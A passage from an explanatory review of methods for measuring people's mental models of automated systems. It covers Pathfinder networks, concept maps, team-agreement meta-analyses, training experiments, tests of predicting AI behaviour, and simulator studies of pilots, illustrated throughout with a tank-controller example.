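$$L = \left(d_1^{\,r} + d_2^{\,r} + \dots + d_k^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the length of a route is the ordinary sum of its distances. Researchers often set $r$ to infinity, which makes the length equal to the largest single distance on the route, so only the order of the ratings matters. That suits human judgements, because the gap between a 2 and a 3 may not mean the same to an operator as the gap between a 6 and a 7. Another parameter, $q$, limits how many links a route may have. The example below has no such limit.

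The *Pathfinder Quick Guide*, a manual for the software, includes a sample file of similarity ratings for five unnamed concepts. Higher numbers mean greater similarity. Suppose the day-shift operator at the tank gave these ratings.

| | Sensor signal | Tank level | Valve | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tank level** | 32 | | | |
| **Valve** | 40 | 49 | | |
| **Manual mode** | 32 | 38 | 53 | |
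| **Automatic mode** | 73 | 63 | 77 | 18 |

Subtracting each rating from 100 gives a distance. The valve and the tank level are 51 apart, but the route between them through automatic mode has distances of 23 and 37. The route's length is the larger of these, 37, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. The valve and manual mode are 47 apart. Any other route from manual mode to the valve starts with a distance of at least 62, so Pathfinder keeps the direct link. Working through all ten pairs leaves four links. Three join automatic mode to the sensor signal, the tank level and the valve, and the fourth joins manual mode to the valve.

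The links have no labels, which is a serious weakness for studying automation. An operator who knows that the valve stops moving in manual mode will rate the valve and manual mode as closely related, and so will an operator who believes that manual mode still corrects large drifts. Their networks can be identical, although the second operator is wrong about the fact that matters most when the sensor fails.

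### Comparing two networks

To score a network, the researcher compares it with one from an expert. According to *Pathfinder Networks*, a guide to the method, Goldsmith and his colleagues devised a measure called $C$, for closeness. It takes each concept in turn, finds its neighbours (the concepts directly linked to it) in both networks, and works out how far the two sets of neighbours overlap. Averaging over all $n$ concepts gives

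$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{|A_i \cup B_i|},$$

where $A_i$ is the set of neighbours of concept $i$ in one network and $B_i$ the set in the other. Identical networks score 1, and networks with no links in common score 0.

Suppose the expert's network has the day operator's four links plus one between manual mode and the sensor signal, because losing the signal triggers manual mode. The night-shift operator's network also has that fifth link, but it connects the tank level to the valve instead of to automatic mode.

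| Concept | Expert's neighbours | Day operator's neighbours | Overlap | Night operator's neighbours | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | automatic, manual | automatic | 1/2 | automatic, manual | 1 |
| Tank level | automatic | automatic | 1 | valve | 0 |
| Valve | automatic, manual | automatic, manual | 1 | automatic, manual, level | 2/3 |
| Manual mode | valve, signal | valve | 1/2 | valve, signal | 1 |
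| Automatic mode | signal, level, valve | signal, level, valve | 1 | signal, valve | 2/3 |
| **C** | | | **0.80** | | **0.67** |

The day operator scores higher despite not connecting the sensor signal to manual mode. The night operator makes that connection but loses marks for a difference that is harmless because the valve does control the tank level.

Nobody has worked out the probability distribution of $C$, so the Pathfinder software uses a simpler ratio, the number of links the two networks share divided by the number found in either. Here it gives the same values as $C$, 0.80 and 0.67, though the two measures can differ. The software also compares the overlap with chance, which is worth doing for small networks. Five concepts make only ten pairs, so someone who placed four links at random would match two of the expert's five on average, and would match all four about 2 per cent of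 the time. Someone who placed five links at random, the same number as the night operator has, would match at least four about 10 per cent of the time.

*Specificity of Structural Assessment of Knowledge* (Trumpower, Sharara and Goldsmith, 2010) uses Pathfinder networks to assess people's knowledge of a subject. A single similarity score may be good enough for grading a course, where one missing link is usually no worse than another, but in a control room a particular missing link could lead an operator to let a tank overflow.

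### Scoring propositions

Concept maps do have labelled links, so a researcher can score what the operator claims about each relation. Suppose a reference model of the tank controller contains six propositions, and an operator states five, four of which match the model. Completeness, the coverage ratio from the cruise-control example, is $4/6$, or 67 per cent. Correctness, the accuracy ratio, is $4/5$, or 80 per cent.

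Two operators can get exactly these scores with very different knowledge.

| Proposition in the reference model | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor measures the level | stated | stated |
| A motor moves the valve | missing | stated |
| The control unit is in the cabinet by the tank | missing | stated |
| In automatic mode, the valve opens further when the level rises | stated | stated |
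| The controller switches to manual when the sensor signal fails | stated | missing |
| In manual mode, the valve stays put until the operator moves it | stated | missing |

As the table stands, both operators stated four of the six statements and added one that doesn't match, so both score 67 per cent for completeness and 80 per cent for correctness. Operator A missed the motor and the cabinet, which hardly matter to someone watching a screen. Operator B missed the condition under which the automation disengages and what happens afterwards.

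A researcher could give the important propositions more weight. If the switch to manual counts five times as much as each of the others, operator A's completeness rises to $8/10$ and operator B's falls to $4/10$. But the researcher then has to justify choosing five. It is simpler to report separately whether each operator knew when the automation disengages, and a reader who disagrees about its importance can still use the result.

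### Whether the methods agree

Hoffman and colleagues defend elicitation largely on the grounds that different methods produce similar results. *Mental Model Assessments* (Evans, Jentsch and Hitt, 2001) tested this by having 36 people use three methods on the same 20 driving terms. Each participant rated pairs of terms for a Pathfinder network, drew a concept map, and sorted cards. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the six possible task orders.

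The three methods agreed very poorly. Results from the same person using different methods, such as a concept map and a card sort, correlated less, on average, than results from different people using the same method. The order of the tasks also affected the results, as one would expect if doing one task changes how people think about the next.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the methods measure different things, because noisy measures can't agree well even when they measure the same thing. If $\rho$ is the correlation between what two methods are really measuring, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the methods (how consistent the results would be on repetition), the correlation one expects to observe is

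$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

If two methods each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only 0.5 even when the underlying quantities they measure are perfectly correlated. A card sort also records less detail than a rating scale, which can lower the correlation further. But if a method's results are too noisy to match those of another method, they are also too noisy to show what an individual operator knows.

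Some comparisons have had better results. *Convergence Or Divergence Of Expert Mental Models* reports a study of how instructors understood behaviours associated with situation awareness. Different measures of how closely the concepts were related agreed substantially, but different groups of experts agreed less. The measures may have agreed because experts have more settled views, which they express consistently whatever the task. Disagreement among experts is a separate problem for anyone scoring operators, because an operator's score will depend on which expert supplied the reference model.

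*Assessing Knowledge Structures* describes a laboratory study of computer training whose results lean towards those of Evans and colleagues. Some of its measures were related to performance after training, but the evidence did not indicate that its two methods captured equivalent aspects of knowledge. So a method can help predict performance even if it does not agree with another method.

The same distinction matters for Nancy Cooke and Anna Rowe's 1994 comparison of elicitation methods. A US Air Force report from the following year, *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge* (Cooke, Rowe and colleagues, 1995), is probably a fuller account of the same research. The researchers studied avionics troubleshooting (finding faults in aircraft electronics) to help computer tutors work out what a student knew. They identified techniques whose results predicted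 how well students found faults. This prediction supports a technique more strongly than agreement between two diagrams does, because finding faults is part of the real job. However, the students were learning to diagnose equipment, whereas an operator has to know what automation will do while it is running.

St-Cyr and Burns (2001), in *Mental Models and the Abstraction Hierarchy*, proposed using the abstraction hierarchy to describe both the operator's mental model and the plant, then checking how well the two descriptions fit. The hierarchy, which builds on Rasmussen's work, describes a plant at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. They left capturing operators' mental models to future work. Their 2002 study reportedly found that the adequacy of people's diagrams did not match how well those people predicted what the system would do.

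There is a good theoretical reason to expect such a mismatch. Converse and colleagues, as cited in the 2022 review, distinguish schemas, which are static structures of knowledge, from mental models, which people can also "run" to make predictions. A Pathfinder network seems much more like a schema, because it records which concepts go together but can't be run to predict, for example, what a valve will do when a sensor fails. *Team mental models* (2000), a review of measurement techniques, bases its choice of method for an industrial case study partly on the assumption that associative networks in memory form the basis of mental models. If that assumption is right, people with good networks should usually make good predictions, but the network is still only indirect evidence of how well they predict.

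The methods seem to agree best when people have settled views and are asked how closely concepts are related. They agree much less when people sort cards into piles for one method and make a diagram for another. There is little reason to expect any of these methods to substitute for a prediction test.

### Agreement within teams

The largest comparison of these methods concerns teams. A shared mental model is team members' similar understanding of their task and each other's roles in it. Researchers have measured shared mental models in so many ways that an earlier review by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found more than 50 terms for different versions of team cognition (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017).

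In their 2010 meta-analysis of measurement, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies covering 1,511 teams. Each study measured how similar the members' mental models were and related this to team process, performance, or both. Process means how members work together, such as how they coordinate, plan and back each other up. The table gives the average correlations from the meta-analysis, corrected for the unreliability of the measures.

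| How the studies represented the structure of knowledge | Correlation of agreement with process | Correlation of agreement with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder networks | .31 (3 studies) | .31 (5 studies) |
| Concept maps or card sorts | .17 (3 studies) | .31 (6 studies) |
| No structure | .05 (9 studies) | .32 (9 studies) |

They conclude that agreement predicts performance whichever kind of measure a study uses, but predicts how a team works together only if the measure captures how knowledge is organised. Agreement measured by questionnaires and rating scales, which don't capture this, had a correlation of −.05 with how teams worked together and .39 with performance. The highest correlation with performance, .56, came from studies that let people describe their mental models without categories supplied by the researcher, but there were only two of these, with 47 teams in total.

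The finding about process is less certain than it looks. For the Pathfinder correlation of .31, the meta-analysis gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of .31 to .31. The interval has no width because the three studies varied no more than expected by chance, so the estimate of real variation between them was zero. The studies covered only 116 teams, so a rough interval for the uncorrected correlation of .28 would run from about .14 to .42. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against detailed comparisons between methods until there are more studies.

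The meta-analysis measured agreement among teammates, so its performance results don't justify giving control-room crews a cheap questionnaire just because structure seems to add nothing. It excluded studies that only compared people with an expert, and studies that reported results only for individuals, which the two researchers say are more common in human factors. The excluded studies are the most likely to show whether an operator understands a machine.

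Two operators on the same shift may have mental models that agree but are wrong. If both mistakenly believe that manual mode corrects large drifts, a tank can overflow. Their agreement can make this more likely, because neither has a reason to question the other.

If two operators both have accurate mental models, they will also largely agree with each other. Suppose they answer the same true-or-false questions about the controller and each gets a share $p$ right. Each is wrong on $1-p$ of the questions, so they disagree on at most $2(1-p)$ of them and agree on at least $2p-1$. If both score 90 per cent, they agree on at least 80 per cent of the answers. The reverse doesn't hold, because two operators who agree on every answer could have any score from 0 to 100 per cent. Some of the link between agreement and performance may therefore come from teams whose members agree because they know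 the right answers.

Agreement between operators is valuable in itself when the subject is teamwork. If two operators both expect one of them to silence the alarm while the other phones the technician, their agreement largely makes that expectation correct. Agreement about the equipment, such as whether a valve will move, doesn't have this effect.

Smith-Jentsch, Campbell and colleagues (2001), in *Measuring teamwork mental models to support training needs assessment, development, and evaluation*, used a card sort to test a computer-based course that aimed to bring trainees' understanding of teamwork closer to an expert model. After an hour of training, the trainees represented teamwork more consistently. A course that taught everyone the same mistake would also increase consistency, so evidence that the trainees learned something true has to come from the comparison with the expert model.

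Some researchers measure similarity and accuracy separately. Lim and Klein (2006) examined the similarity and accuracy of team mental models in a field study, and *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability* (2010) distinguishes similarity from quality and measures each with networks, priority rankings and importance ratings. For a control-room crew, a researcher could collect one set of maps and compare them with each other and with a reference model of the plant. If the maps agreed closely but were inaccurate, that would show that the whole crew shared a misunderstanding.

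## Questionnaires and prediction tests in controlled studies

A crew can share a misunderstanding for years without harm if it never affects what anyone does. To find out whether understanding changes behaviour, researchers run controlled experiments in which they give groups different information about a system, test what each group understands, and compare how the groups act.

A researcher could tell half of a group of trainees that the tank's controller switches to manual when the sensor signal fails, and teach the other half only the steps for running the tank. A short test would check that the informed trainees had understood this. The researcher would then simulate a sensor failure and time how long each trainee took to start moving the valve by hand.

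If the researcher assigns trainees at random, a reliable difference in timing must come from the information. If the informed trainees react no faster, the test shows whether they failed to learn the fact or learned it and didn't use it. Even if they react faster, the test can't prove that the new belief was the reason, because hearing about sensor failures might make people more watchful. Researchers can check for this by adding a fault that the information doesn't help with, such as a stuck valve. If the informed trainees also notice that fault sooner, they are probably just paying more attention.

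### Ratings of understanding and tests of it

In a questionnaire, researchers can ask people to rate the statement "I understand what the controller does in manual mode" from 1 to 5. They can also tell people that the controller is in manual mode and the level is rising, and ask what the valve will do. Only the prediction question has a correct answer, so only it tests understanding. The rating is worth collecting as a record of confidence, but given Rozenblit and Keil's finding, a high average is poor evidence that a group understands the controller.

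Other questions are even less like a test of what people know about the system. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of telling people about an AI system's strengths and weaknesses, asked participants to rate on a slider how much they had relied on the AI's suggestions, and to say what share of their bonus they would give up to receive them. Someone could answer both questions without knowing which cases the AI gets wrong.

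Prediction tests come in two main forms, which *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines for AI systems. In forward simulation, the person sees a case and says what the system will do. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the case to try to make the system respond differently. If $f(x)$ is the system's response to case $x$, a forward answer $\hat{y}$ is correct when $\hat{y} = f(x)$, and a counterfactual answer $x'$ is correct when $f(x') \neq f(x)$.

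A counterfactual question for the tank operator might be: "The level is rising and the valve isn't moving. What one change would make it move by itself?" An operator who has only memorised that the valve sometimes freezes could answer the forward question but would struggle with this one, because it requires knowing which condition is keeping the valve still.

Feedback during a test also affects what the test measures. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI would classify a plotted data series as Class A or Class B, using a heatmap that supposedly showed which part of the plot mattered to the AI. The researchers revealed the AI's actual classification after each prediction during training, but withheld it during the test because people who get feedback keep learning. With two classes, guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

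### Learning a control panel

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; published as a journal article in 1984) describes an early experiment of this kind. Forty people learned to use a panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Their goal was to make one of the lights flash.

Half of the participants first learned a "device model", a simple account of what was inside the panel. They read that the panel fired the phasers, or energy weapons, on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector controlled which accumulator fed the phasers. These participants studied a block diagram and had to answer all 12 questions on a multiple-choice test correctly before going on. The other half learned by rote. Both groups then had identical training in ten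 procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

| Measure | With the device model | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken when one was available, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

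The model group saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures but had spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the device model. The extra study therefore had a net benefit only in how people used the panel afterwards.

The benefit also varied widely between situations. A week later, in normal operation with the main accumulator, 99 per cent of the model group's responses were correct, against 95 per cent for the rote group. When the secondary accumulator had failed and people needed to switch to the main one, the figures were 100 and 63 per cent. When the phasers themselves had failed, only 11 per cent of the model group's responses were correct, against 21 per cent for the rote group. In that case a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other one, but most people in both groups tried it anyway. The model group had passed a test that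 included a question about this light, so they had evidently learned what it meant, at least for long enough to pass, but most of them did not use it to diagnose the fault.

Knowing the device model also sometimes led people to decide wrongly that the panel couldn't work and never press the firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of the model group's errors but only 5 per cent of the rote group's, although the model group made fewer errors overall. Kieras and Bovair argue that this uneven pattern rules out greater motivation as a general explanation for the model group's better results.

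In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On their first run through the malfunctions, those who knew the device model needed an average of 9.2 actions per malfunction, and those who didn't needed 23.1. Over the whole experiment, 45 per cent of button presses by people without the model made no sense given how the device worked, such as pressing a button with the power off, compared with 11 per cent for people with the model. By their final runs, the two groups performed about equally well. Trial and error was enough on a small panel where mistakes did no harm, but operators can't learn to handle failures that way in a chemical plant.

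Kieras later concluded in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that a device model helps because people can use it to work out the exact steps, and that knowing the system's overall function or the principles behind it is not important. This suggests that a test of the tank operator should focus more on what controls the valve, and when that changes, than on what the controller is for. However, Kieras and Bovair's participants never had to decide which of several alarms to deal with first, and an operator who does might still need to know what each system is for.

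When the researchers asked everyone to describe the device afterwards, most of the rote group had recognised the power switch, and many had worked out how the controls were related. The experiment therefore didn't really compare people with a mental model to people without one.

### Training data-centre operators

Kieras and Bovair recruited their participants with advertisements on a university campus. Lin, Bai and Hao (2014), in *Effectiveness of Mental Model-Based Training for Complex System Operators*, tested 46 working operators at a company data centre in China that supports online transactions. The centre has five connected subsystems, and each shift team has one operator per subsystem. When something breaks, every subsystem shows its own symptoms, and the five operators have to find the common cause together.

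Supervisors chose ten of these symptoms, and each operator marked every pair as related or unrelated, 45 judgements in all. The researchers correlated each operator's answers with an expert's network. A score of 1 meant complete agreement and 0 meant no relation. Then 23 operators who were about to start a month of rotating shifts had two hours of training. They studied their own networks, compared them with their teammates', looked at the expert's network, and agreed on a version for the team. Another 23 operators, who worked regular hours that month, had no training.

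About two weeks after the month ended, everyone took the test again with a different set of symptoms. The trained group's average score had dropped from 0.366 to 0.048, and the untrained group's from 0.392 to 0.043. The difference between the groups was not significant.

The second test was probably much harder than the first or had a worse answer key, since experienced operators are unlikely to have lost nearly all their understanding of the data centre in about two months. Everyone scored close to zero, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement, and the low scores don't show that the training failed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this possible problem with the test and advise future researchers to check that their test materials are equivalent.

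The researchers couldn't simply have repeated the first test, because the trained operators had seen the expert's answers. A better design would use two sets of symptoms, with half of each group starting with one set and half with the other. Any difference in difficulty between the sets would then show up before the training began.

The trained operators rated the course 4.31 out of 5 on average. They also reported reflecting more often than the untrained group when they worked ineffectively (averages of 3.78 and 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 5). However, this behaviour was self-reported, and the trained operators had just spent a month on rotating shifts, which may affect how people work with colleagues. Ratings alone would have made the course look like a clear success.

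### Drivers and adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors don't work in every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment in which drivers started with different beliefs about such a system. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, Beggiato's doctoral thesis, describes the experiment and a later study on real roads.

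The researchers divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17. One group read a correct description of the system, another read an idealised one that left out its problems, and the third read an incorrect one that warned of extra problems which never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using an identical system. The researchers measured the drivers' mental models with a questionnaire.

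With experience, all three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group, but their levels of trust did not. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct description and among those who had read about the extra problems, although the latter started lower. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, and so met problems they did not expect, trust declined over the three drives and did not recover.

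The drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive, and the amount they did indicated how much attention they thought they could spare. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when the system might reach one of its limits. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after they had experienced the limit themselves. This evidence of the two groups' beliefs is indirect, but it is consistent with their questionnaire answers.

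Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. In the simulator, this made the third group's beliefs more accurate, because their extra problems were false. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015) also reports a road study in which fifteen drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours of driving. Real limits that they hadn't encountered tended to fade from their mental models, which made their beliefs less accurate.

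Drivers can't easily tell a false warning from a true warning about something rare. Suppose a warning describes a limit that drivers meet on one drive in a hundred. After ten drives, about 90 per cent of them ($0.99^{10}$) would not have met it. Operators have the same problem with rare failures. A test given straight after training will probably overstate what they know a year later, and only repeated testing would show by how much.

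The drivers in these studies were new to the system. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared users and non-users when the system failed to handle a critical situation. The users' mental models influenced how they reacted, but the study found no effect of trust. This suggests that measuring trust is not a substitute for measuring understanding. However, the study had only 26 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .39 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust.

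In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues varied the system rather than its description. Fifteen drivers used a simulated cruise control over ten days, with its reliability set at 100, 50 or 0 per cent. This is a good way to study how experience shapes a mental model, but each condition had only about five drivers.

Most of this research is about how mental models form and how they affect trust and acceptance. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* notes a general lack of research on how the quality of a driver's mental model affects performance and safety. Its simulator study aimed to relate the quality of drivers' mental models directly to their performance and safety.

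Large surveys can estimate how common a misunderstanding is among drivers, which an experiment with 51 people can't. But the respondents own different cars with different software, so the correct answer can differ between them. A survey also can't show what a driver would do when the system reaches its limit. We can learn little about pilots from either surveys or experiments with drivers, because pilots' training covers cockpit modes in far more detail.

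### Predicting what an AI system will get right

A level controller responds the same way whenever conditions are the same, and its designers can list those conditions. No such list exists for an AI system that writes text or answers questions, so researchers more often ask people to predict its successes and failures.

Sanchez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that understanding a system's inner workings can help people use it, including a study by Kulesza and colleagues (2012) of how the soundness of people's mental models affected their efforts to personalise an intelligent agent. For ways of testing understanding, they cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2020) on explanations of AI that learns by trial and error, and by Nourani and colleagues (2021), who reported that anchoring on first impressions affects both people's mental models and their reliance on a system.

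*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) models how people generalise from one answer to another. For example, someone who sees a system solve a multivariable calculus problem will probably assume that it can solve simpler, single-variable problems, but it may not be able to. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans.

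People seem to use themselves as a guide to an AI's choices as well. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made decisions and predicted the average choice GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would make on a person's behalf. The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0 matches the average human choice and 1 matches the model's. If people gave away $40 on average, the model gave $80 and people predicted $50, the score would be 0.25. On average, the predictions were substantially closer to the human choices than to the model's. The finding is about how people guess, so it wouldn't necessarily change with a newer model.

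*Neural Transparency* (2025) shows why a correlation isn't enough to establish that people predict well. Participants read the instructions given to a chatbot and predicted, from 0 to 10, how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions correlated with the measured levels for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, but they consistently overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones. For example, predictions of 7, 8 and 9 correlate perfectly with true values of 3, 4 and 5, even though each is four points too high. The study measured the traits from activity inside the model, not from what the chatbot wrote, so it doesn't directly show how wrong people would be about the chatbot's conversations.

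*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared participants' beliefs about an algorithm's objective with its actual objective. Participants whose beliefs matched completely predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5 per cent accuracy, and those with a high match reached 90 per cent. High or complete matches were common only when the objective was available, compact and aligned, meaning roughly that it was a single familiar idea that the algorithm applied much as a person would. Under those conditions 61 per cent of participants had such a match, compared with fewer than 1 per cent under the other conditions.

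Eight per cent of participants scored 80 per cent or more while holding an idea that matched the objective poorly or not at all. A wrong idea can give the right answers if it agrees with the correct one on the cases tested. For example, an operator who believes that a valve responds to the high-level alarm, rather than to the level itself, will predict correctly whenever the alarm matches the level. The test can reveal this mistake only if it includes a case where the two differ, such as one with a broken alarm. So people can sometimes predict a system's behaviour well without understanding it, much as Berry and Broadbent's participants could control a system without understanding it.

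Better understanding doesn't always change behaviour. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people would rely less on an AI tool that failed at easy tasks than on one that failed at hard ones. Participants bid for the right to use the tool. The researchers found evidence that the type of error changed how well people expected the tool to perform, but found no significant effect on reliance. A researcher who measured only reliance might have concluded that people hadn't noticed the difference.

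*From Use to Oversight* (2026) is closer in design to the control-panel experiment. It gave 48 people either a functional description of an AI writing assistant, about what it does, or a structural one, about how it works. Of the suggestions people accepted, 22 per cent contained grammatical errors in the functional group and 11 per cent in the structural group. These figures appear in the account of recruitment, so they probably come from a pilot. If the full study shows the same difference, it would suggest that knowing how a system works helps people check its output as well as operate it.

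Researchers can also control how well the AI performs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used a simulated assistant that helped with grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Because the researchers set how well it performed on each task, they could compare that with how well people believed it performed. Using a real assistant would make the study more realistic, but its makers might change it before the study ended.

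### Choosing the test cases

Suppose an operator at the tank takes a prediction test with 20 cases. Sixteen are routine, with the controller in automatic mode, the sensor working and the level rising or falling. The other four are boundary cases, where the controller stops behaving as usual, for instance because the sensor signal has failed. The operator gets all the routine cases right but only one boundary case. The overall score is $17/20$, or 85 per cent, but it is only 25 per cent on the boundary cases, where the automation needs supervision.

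The 85 per cent depends on how many boundary cases the researcher chose to include. If the operator still got every routine case and a quarter of the boundary cases right, the overall scores on 20-case tests with different numbers of boundary cases would be as follows:

| Routine cases | Boundary cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 85% |
| 12 | 8 | 70% |
| 8 | 12 | 55% |
| 4 | 16 | 40% |

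The operator's knowledge is the same in every row. Even a test with the same mix of cases as real work wouldn't solve the problem, because if only one case in a thousand were a boundary case, the same operator would score 99.9 per cent.

A colleague who gets 13 routine cases and all four boundary cases right would also score 85 per cent on the original test, but would be much safer to leave in charge when the sensor fails. Someone who assumed that the controller always behaves as it does in automatic mode would score 80 per cent without knowing that manual mode exists. The operator's 85 per cent looks less impressive by comparison, because it is only one correct answer better.

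Reporting the two scores separately shows the weakness, but four boundary cases are too few to measure it well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for one correct answer out of four runs from about 1 to 81 per cent. With five correct out of 20, it would run from about 9 to 49 per cent. A researcher who wants to know whether an individual operator understands failures therefore needs a test consisting mostly of failures, or at least one with many more failures than occur in a normal week.

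The same issue affects Kieras and Bovair's results. Half of their test trials were normal ones, which almost everyone got right. Averaging their figures for the eight malfunctions alone gives 59 per cent correct for the model group after a week and 51 per cent for the rote group, compared with overall scores of 78 and 71 per cent. The device model would have looked extremely valuable if the test had used only the failed secondary accumulator, and slightly harmful if it had used only the failed phasers.

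A test should also include cases that look like failures but aren't, because otherwise people can do well by always predicting failure. At the tank, one such case might be a sensor that is due for maintenance but still working. Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, proposes a driving study with another useful distinction, between situations that people met in training and similar new ones. One group would train only on routine situations and the other on extreme ones as well. About a month later, both would drive through familiar and new situations of each kind. Results on the new situations would help separate people who can work out an answer from those who only remember one.

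For a system like the tank controller, a researcher can find boundary cases by noting every condition in the design that changes how the valve responds. For an AI system, the researcher has to run the system on many tasks and see where it fails. Those failures may not be where people expect them, so a test built from tasks that look difficult to the researcher could miss important failures. The researcher would also have to rerun the tasks whenever the system changed, since a prediction that was wrong for the old version might be right for the new one.

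## Simulator studies with professional operators

A simulator lets researchers stage a failure in something close to a normal shift and watch how operators respond. In a control room, a sensor may fail during a phone call while three other alarms are sounding. A written prediction test, by contrast, gives operators plenty of time and only one thing to think about.

In a simulator, researchers can also decide when a surprise happens. *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found an average of about three surprises per pilot per year, and fewer than 10 per cent of the cases that the researchers reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state. At that rate, a researcher who followed a single pilot would wait about four months for a surprise and more than three years for one that led to an undesired aircraft state.

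Operators' behavior in a simulator is only indirect evidence of what they understand. The strength of that evidence depends on the scenario and on whether the researchers also ask the operators questions.

### Building a scenario around a gap

Suppose a researcher wants to know which operators at the tank believe that manual mode still corrects large drifts. The scenario has to include a moment when this belief would change what an operator does. That should happen only when the controller is in manual mode and the level is drifting, because operators who understand manual mode will then move the valve and the others will wait. If the level is steady, everyone leaves the valve alone. They also leave it alone if the level rises in automatic mode, because they rightly expect the controller to deal with it.

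Some operators who understand manual mode perfectly well will also wait, because they haven't noticed the label. One action can fit several different mental models, a problem that researchers have also analysed formally. How much the waiting reveals depends on how often operators without the gap do the same thing. If $G$ means that an operator has the gap and $W$ that the operator waits, then

$$P(G \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(W \mid G)\,P(G) + P(W \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}.$$

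Suppose half of the operators don't understand manual mode, and 90 per cent of them wait. Of the operators who do understand it, 30 per cent wait because they missed the label. The chance that an operator who waits doesn't understand manual mode is $0.45/0.60$, or 75 per cent. If someone playing a colleague says aloud that the controller has gone to manual, and this cuts the share of waiting operators from 30 to 5 per cent among those who understand the mode but doesn't change it among the others, the chance rises to $0.45/0.475$, or about 95 per cent.

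With the announcement, the scenario no longer tests whether operators notice a change of mode by themselves. A researcher who wants to test both noticing and understanding could include two failures, the first without an announcement and the second with one. An operator who misses the first but handles the second probably understands manual mode but didn't see the label.

A scenario is also more useful if the operator has only one sensible action. If an operator could reasonably either adjust the valve or shut off the flow into the tank, the choice may reflect habit more than understanding.

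### Airline pilots and the flight management system

Nadine Sarter and David Woods built a scenario of this kind for pilots of the Boeing 737-300. Pilots control the aircraft's flight management system in two main ways. They can type in a route, which the system then follows without further instructions, or they can use a panel to select a mode and dial in a heading, speed or altitude. The system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or when its speed becomes unsafe.

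Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together work that they also published as journal articles in 1992 and 1994. To find out where pilots had trouble, they first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45 per cent agreed that they still didn't understand some of the system's modes and features. The figure was 54 per cent among pilots with no earlier experience of a highly automated cockpit and 11 per cent among the 19 who had some.

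The questionnaire also asked for specific incidents. In one, the aircraft reached the point where it should have begun its descent but stayed level, while its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. The crew eventually realised that they hadn't updated the cruising altitude in the computer after air traffic control gave them a lower one. The response rate was 15 per cent, so the percentages may not represent the airline's pilots well, but Sarter and Woods mainly wanted real difficulties to build into a test. They gathered more by watching ten crews train for the aircraft.

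In the test, 20 pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300, and six were about to finish part of their training for it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what each pilot did. During quiet stretches, the researchers asked what the system would do next or how the pilot would handle some problem, without stopping the flight.

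One of their questions could expose a wrong belief that normally does no harm. Before take-off, the instructor set a pointer on the engine display to one thrust value while the computer held another, and the pilot had to say which value the automatic throttle would use. The two values usually match, so a pilot who wrongly believed that the throttle followed the pointer would still usually be right about the thrust.

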